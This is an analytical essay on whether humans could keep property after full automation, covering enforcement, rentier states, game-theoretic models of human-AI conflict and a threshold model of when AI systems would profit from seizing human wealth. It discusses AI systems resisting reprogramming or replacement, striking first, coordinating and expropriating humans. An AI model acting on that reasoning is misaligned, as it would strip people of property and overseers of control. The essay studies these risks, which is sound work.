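
### Cheaper checking

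Defenders of the ownership argument can reply that AI would make checking much easier. An AI auditor could compare every record at every institution each night, whereas human auditors now examine samples. In the Dole case, it might have matched the millions of trades for a small fraction of the $115.8 million settlement. But it would still have needed records that most firms didn't send and the court had no practical way to compel. It would also have needed a ruling on who deserved the money, because the contracts governing borrowed shares left room for dispute.

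Cryptography could let savers check that a custodian holds the shares it owes them without trusting the auditor. The custodian can publish a short code, computed from all its customers' balances, that lets each customer verify that the total includes hers. An outsider then compares the total with the shares the custodian has. Some crypto exchanges already publish such proofs. Convincing fake documents would not defeat the method, because changing a balance after publication would change the code.

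Only a few customers need to check. If a custodian left out 1 percent of accounts at random and 500 customers checked theirs, the chance that at least one would find hers missing is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

Checking by savers fails if the custodian can predict who will never look, such as people with dementia or those who have forgotten an old account. It also fails if everyone relies on the same AI model to check. Savers would do better with checking programs from different developers, each simple enough for a human expert to inspect line by line. These programs can be far simpler than a system that manages a fund, so people might be able to verify what they own long after they stop understanding how it earns money.

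An accurate record of ownership does not force anyone to pay the owner. Most of Russia's small investors could not sell their foreign shares, even though they could prove which ones they owned and Euroclear did not dispute it.

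## Who would enforce human claims

A property right needs a record of who owns something and someone willing and able to enforce it. If a tenant stops paying rent, the landlord can show a judge her deed, the judge can order the tenant to leave, and a sheriff can remove him. Most tenants pay because they know this could happen. If the sheriff stopped coming, the deed would still be accurate, but the landlord would have to collect the rent or remove the tenant herself.

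In 1832 the US Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, which federal treaties protected. President Andrew Jackson did not enforce the ruling, and in 1838 the army drove most of the Cherokee from their land.

People still enforce property claims, and most of them own something. In a fully automated economy, AI systems could do the work of judges, sheriffs and soldiers. Human owners would then depend on whoever directed those systems, which might be a government or the systems themselves.

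### Why governments need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and military service. In the OECD's mostly rich member countries, personal income taxes and social security contributions provide about half of tax revenue, and both come mainly from wages. Even autocratic governments have had reason to educate their people. Kulveit and colleagues think this education helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies two generations later.

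A government that spends $150,000 on a child's schooling can hope to recover the money from taxes on her earnings. If she will never earn anything, the government gets no money back, and a rival that spends the $150,000 on computer chips will grow faster. Competing governments could therefore face pressure to spend less on people, even if their leaders wish those people well.

Soldiers and police also limit what a government can do, because they can refuse orders. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Robots would refuse only if someone had designed them to. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance could let a government stop protests before they begin.

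This shows that people would lose some of their means of stopping a government from abandoning them. It doesn't follow that a government would abandon them once it could do so without much harm to itself.

### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already need little from their citizens because they live on oil money. Political scientists call them rentier states. Ross's *Politics of the resource curse* traces the term's modern meaning to Hossein Mahdavy, who in 1970 applied it to states that receive large payments from foreigners. Hazem Beblawi later added that the money goes directly to the state and that few people help to produce it. A government that lived on taxes from automated firms would resemble a rentier state in that few people would help to produce its revenue.

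Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* describes two decades of research arguing that oil makes autocracy, bad administration and civil conflict more likely. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for growing resource wealth to make them less democratic.

Kuwait shows that citizens of an oil state can live well but have little power. They pay no income tax, and most of those who work have government jobs. In May 2024 the emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. The government has since revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who became Kuwaiti through marriage. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which shows that existing institutions can survive a change in the government's source of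 income.

Irwin and colleagues want legislatures to tax AI before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. Once a law directs the money to the public, a government has to repeal that law openly to use the money for other purposes.

The comparison with oil states is imperfect. Unlike oil, automated firms can move abroad, so owners who still decide where their firms invest have some leverage over the government. But oil states still recruit soldiers and officials from their own people, which a fully automated state would not have to do.

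### Votes and the power to disrupt

Rich countries might keep supporting people who can't work, as Trammell and Ho hope, and voters can remove a government that stops. But only about one person in eight lives in a liberal democracy, according to the V-Dem Institute. Thezvi doubts that voters would keep control once they no longer provided economic or military power.

An election changes who governs only if officials and soldiers obey the winner. If a president ignored the result today, civil servants could refuse to work for him and crowds could block the streets. Under full automation, the outcome might depend on whom the machines obeyed. Police robots might protect an election better than human police do if they followed court orders and no leader could secretly reprogram them. But if they obeyed only the president, voters would have little power to stop him.

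People might still be able to do enough damage to deter mistreatment. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast on AI safety, the writer Guive Assadi points out that insurgents often do great damage to much stronger opponents. Filan adds that a richer AI economy would have more for humans to destroy, though it might also have better security. But others would have a reason to disarm a group that can do serious damage, and Assadi is not at all optimistic about what would happen to humans who attacked AI systems.

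### Assadi's argument

Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, considers AI systems that could easily defeat humans and no longer need their work. He argues that such systems would still have reason to respect human property if they owned property themselves. His argument has four premises:

1. AI systems own things that help them pursue their goals.
2. Those things are worth much less if owners can't trust that they are secure.
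3. Taking human property would damage that trust among AI systems.
4. No AI system or group of them can do without the others.

If all four are true, AI systems would leave human property alone out of self-interest, whether or not they cared about people.

Assadi gives the example of Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. He thinks they don't mainly because everyone else would wonder who might be next. People who expect to lose what they build have little reason to work or invest.

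The numbers support him in this case. Dividing $1 trillion among all other Americans would give each about $2,900. It equals only about 0.5 percent of what all American households own. If the seizure made everything else in the country worth 1 percent less, the other states would lose more than they gained.

Assadi uses Soviet Russia as an example of what happens when property becomes insecure. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation, requisitioned food from peasants and suppressed private trade. Assadi told Filan that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. A civil war was also under way, so expropriation can't explain the whole collapse. The Bolsheviks also took property from people whose work the economy needed, whereas after full automation the economy would no longer need human work.

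In the world Assadi imagines, AI systems earn wages and can own land and shares. Humans don't own the AI systems, but they can own data centers, land and other firms. He expects AI systems to control most property eventually. His argument therefore supports the claim that people could still buy what they need, but not that their spending would still determine what the economy makes.

His argument also has conditions. There must be many AI systems with different abilities, and they must have developed gradually within the human legal system. A single AI system that quickly outgrew the world economy would not need anyone's trust. The systems must also not hate humans or be able to coordinate perfectly, since a group that acted as one would not need property rules among its members.

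Assadi puts the chance of a "software intelligence explosion", one especially fast route to such a system, at 5 to 10 percent. In this scenario, AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without needing more chips. This requires software efficiency to at least double each time total research effort doubles. He thinks there is about an even chance that software has recently improved that fast, but he doubts this would continue with a fixed supply of chips.

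In the interview, he guessed that the overall risk of an outcome such as human extinction or slavery is roughly 5 to 10 percent if AI systems receive property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He did not derive these figures from a model.

### Peace through trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein also want AI systems to own property, but they expect trade to prevent conflict. They model humans and AI systems as players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, though both would be better off if neither did.

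The conflict begins with ordinary business decisions. A company whose AI system shares 40 percent of its goals would rather have one that shares 80 percent, so it wants to reprogram or replace the system. The system can't achieve its own goals if that happens, so it has reason to resist, and each side then has reason to strike first. These illustrative numbers show how well the AI systems do in each case:

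| | Humans hold back | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems hold back | 3 | 0 |
| AI systems attack | 4 | 1 |

The AI systems do better by attacking, whatever humans do. If humans face the same payoffs, both sides attack and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if neither had attacked.

Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening AI systems with punishment would not help much, because the systems already expect their owners to shut them down. A promise not to shut them down would be hard to believe, since humans could break it later. A contract to keep the peace would not work either, because after a war there might be nobody left to sue.

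The two sides could, however, make many small contracts. For example, humans might supply computing power in return for a cancer drug. If future trade is worth 2 to each side, the payoff from mutual peace rises from 3 to 5, while attacking peaceful humans still yields 4, so peace becomes the best response to peace. But attacking is still the best response to an attack, so each side has to believe that the other won't attack.

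If humans no longer had anything to trade that AI systems couldn't get more cheaply elsewhere, the payoff from mutual peace would fall back to 3 and the dilemma would return. Assadi's argument does not depend on human labor, because it relies on attacks harming the attacker. If seizing human property made AI systems distrust one another, and this lowered the payoff from attacking peaceful humans from 4 to 2, peace would be the better choice for them.

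### Could AI systems exclude humans?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply that AI systems could take from humans without distrusting one another. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, published on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes that he steals from his neighbors. Two AI systems could likewise agree to respect each other's property without agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans who can't defend it.

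AI systems may also have better ways to establish trust with each other. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two AIs could inspect each other's minds or jointly build a new system to represent them both. Humans could not take part safely, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one meant to cheat them.

Thezvi quotes Yudkowsky comparing a human legal claim against superintelligent AI to a crayon note waved at the sea. Thezvi also endorses an objection from Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, that humans would lose their share of capital and their ability to use force, so their threats would stop working, and they would then lose control of the state as well.

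Assadi's main answer to the exclusion objection is that some AI systems would have to worry about being excluded next. An AI system that earns good wages today may be obsolete in ten years and have only its savings. If stronger systems had taken everything from humans because humans no longer worked, the obsolete system would have reason to expect the same treatment. Assadi thinks even the strongest systems might refrain from taking humans' property, because weaker ones could respond by demanding higher pay or refusing to work.

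Filan tested this with an example in which the strongest systems do 60 percent of all work, weaker ones do 40 percent and humans do none. He pointed out that a strike by the weaker systems might not stop the strongest ones, which could seize the weaker systems' computers and run copies of themselves there. Assadi replied that the weaker systems could destroy their data centers first, and that small, cheap systems might always be the best choice for simple jobs.

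Other AI systems could read a seizure of human property as following either of two rules. "Take from owners who no longer work" would threaten every system that might become obsolete, while "take from humans" would threaten no AI system, because none can become human. Assadi argues that uncertainty about which rule applies would protect people. Systems that could read one another's plans might remove that uncertainty, but Assadi doubts they could do so fully, because today's neural networks are hard to interpret, even for the systems themselves, and a jointly built AI could contain a hidden flaw that favored one side.

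He also argues that differences in ability don't usually lead to theft among parties under the same law. Amazon has contracts and software that a man selling ice cream on a beach couldn't understand, yet it doesn't take his cart. People don't trade with ants, he says, because ants can't understand an offer, whereas humans can. But courts and police that Amazon doesn't control also protect the ice cream seller. The comparison would be much less reassuring if the stronger party ran the courts.

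Past expropriations give the critics some support. Between 1536 and 1540 Henry VIII closed England's monasteries and took their land, commonly estimated at about a quarter of the country's farmland. Tens of thousands of people in the north rebelled, but he defeated them. He sold much of the land to other landowners and gave many monks pensions. The buyers still considered their own land valuable, and many of them became firm defenders of the new titles.

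Uganda's economy, by contrast, suffered badly after Idi Amin expelled the country's Asian minority in 1972 and took their businesses. Those expelled had run much of the country's trade and industry. Humans who lived only on investment returns would be more like the monks, because production would not depend on their work.

Assadi argues that removing the Cherokee hurt even the United States, because other Native nations became less willing to negotiate. But American settlers stayed confident in their own land titles. Distrust spread mainly among people who resembled the victims, as one would expect if the exclusion objection is right. Assadi considers Tasmania, where British settlers destroyed Aboriginal society in the nineteenth century, the clearest case in which the takers benefited from taking everything. He stresses that the two groups had never shared a legal system. But the Cherokee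 had treaties and a favorable Supreme Court ruling and were still removed, so a shared legal system does not guarantee protection.

Even if most AI systems had good reason to refrain, one of them might not. Filan suggested that each system might have a 0.5 percent chance of taking some human property, after which the others would have less reason to hold back. With 200 independent systems, the chance that at least one would start is

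1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%

Assadi found this concerning but thought AI systems might police one another, as the US government should have policed settlers on Cherokee land. He also thought denying AI systems rights would make them more likely to unite against humans, as enslaved people have sometimes united against all free people.

### When taking would pay

A simple model shows how the size of the human share affects whether AI systems would take it. Suppose humans own a fraction h of all wealth and AI systems, acting together, own the rest. If the AI systems take the human share, there is a probability p that trust breaks down and a fraction c of all wealth is lost.

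With total wealth set at 1, the AI systems have 1 − h if they leave humans alone. If they take everything, they can expect to have

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (1 − c) = 1 − pc

AI systems therefore gain by seizing human wealth when h, the human share of total wealth, is greater than p times c, where p is the chance that a seizure causes a loss and c is the fraction of all wealth lost. If there is a 10 percent chance of losing half of all wealth, the threshold is a human share of 5 percent. Suppose total wealth is 1,000. If humans own 30, AI systems have 970 without a seizure and can expect only 950 with one, so they have no financial reason to seize it. If humans own 200, a seizure would take AI systems from 800 to an expected 950.

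The table shows the human share above which taking pays.

| Chance of a breakdown | 20% of wealth lost | 50% lost | 90% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| 50% | 10% | 25% | 45% |

A small human share is therefore safer than a large one, as long as the damage from a breakdown doesn't depend on how much the AI systems take. This fits thezvi's suggestion that AI systems might expropriate humans if humans were not losing their wealth fast enough. It also creates a conflict for defenders of ownership, who want to conclude both that humans would keep their property and that they would steer production. Steering production would require a large share, which AI systems would have more reason to take.

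The most dangerous period would begin when AI systems became able to take human property and end when the human share fell below the threshold. In the earlier example where AI systems start with 1 percent of capital, the human share falls to 5 percent after about 188 years if AI systems save 4 percentage points more of their wealth each year than humans do, or after about 50 years if the gap is 15 points. Humans would need some other protection during this period, such as control over the machines that enforce the law.

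The model leaves out several things that could raise the threshold. AI systems might dislike risk, and if they cared equally about every percentage change in their wealth, the threshold would rise from 5 to 6.7 percent. Human resistance could also raise it. If a fight was certain to destroy 3 percent of all wealth, a seizure would be worthwhile only if humans owned nearly 8 percent. AI systems might also care about people or want to keep their promises.

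Other omissions make humans less safe than the model implies. It treats AI systems as one group that bears all the damage from a breakdown, but a smaller group could keep all the seized wealth while others suffered most of the damage. Suppose a group that owns 20 percent of wealth takes the entire human share, with the same 10 percent risk that half of all wealth is lost. The group gains on average if humans own more than about 1 percent. A human share of 3 percent would therefore be safe from all AI systems acting together but not from this group, unless the others stopped it.

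The probability of a breakdown could also change. If AI systems learned to verify one another's intentions and that probability fell to 0.1 percent, the threshold would drop to 0.05 percent. The systems could also take a little at a time, in ways that alarmed nobody.

### Losing property lawfully

Taxes, fees and inflation can reduce what people own without breaking any law. They are unlikely to frighten other owners if the same rules apply to everyone.

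A retired woman whose house stands on land worth $500,000 would pay $5,000 a year under a 1 percent land tax. If land prices rise by 16 percent a year along with a fast-growing economy, after 20 years her land will be worth about $9.7 million and the tax will be about $97,000. If her income has grown more slowly, she will have to sell. She would be rich, but she might not be able to buy land anywhere else. In 1978 California's voters used their control over the law to protect homeowners from a milder version of this problem, by limiting how fast a property's taxable value could rise.

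Governments can also force owners to sell. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the US Supreme Court allowed a Connecticut city to take homes against their owners' will for a private development plan, as long as it compensated them. Governments could use the same power to take land for data centers while leaving people's wealth on paper unchanged.

A fee that is the same for everyone takes a larger share from people who have less. A yearly charge of $500 per investment account takes 5 percent of an account with $10,000 but 0.05 percent of one with $1 million. Inflation would also hurt anyone whose income was fixed in money, as it did German bondholders. Even if no politician voted to cut it, a basic income fixed at $20,000 would lose about half its purchasing power in ten years at 7 percent inflation.

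If such rules cost human owners an extra 2 percent of their wealth each year compared with AI owners, human holdings would shrink by almost two thirds relative to AI holdings in 50 years, even if both groups saved equally.

AI systems that own property would have some reason to oppose high wealth taxes, since they would pay most of them, but whether they lost overall would depend on who received the money. Suppose humans own 50 out of total wealth of 1,000, AI systems own the rest, and a 4 percent tax raises 40. Humans pay 2 and AI systems pay 38. If the government spends all 40 on computing for AI systems, they gain the 2 that humans paid. If it divides the 40 among people, humans gain a net 38. Depending on how the money is spent, the tax could slowly take away what people own or provide most of their income.

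People could choose between these uses as long as they controlled the legislature. Salib and Goldstein think AI systems probably don't need political rights, so humans could keep all the votes. But Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI systems to recommend, write and interpret laws. A legislator might then vote for a new schedule of account fees without realizing that it would move property from people to AI systems.
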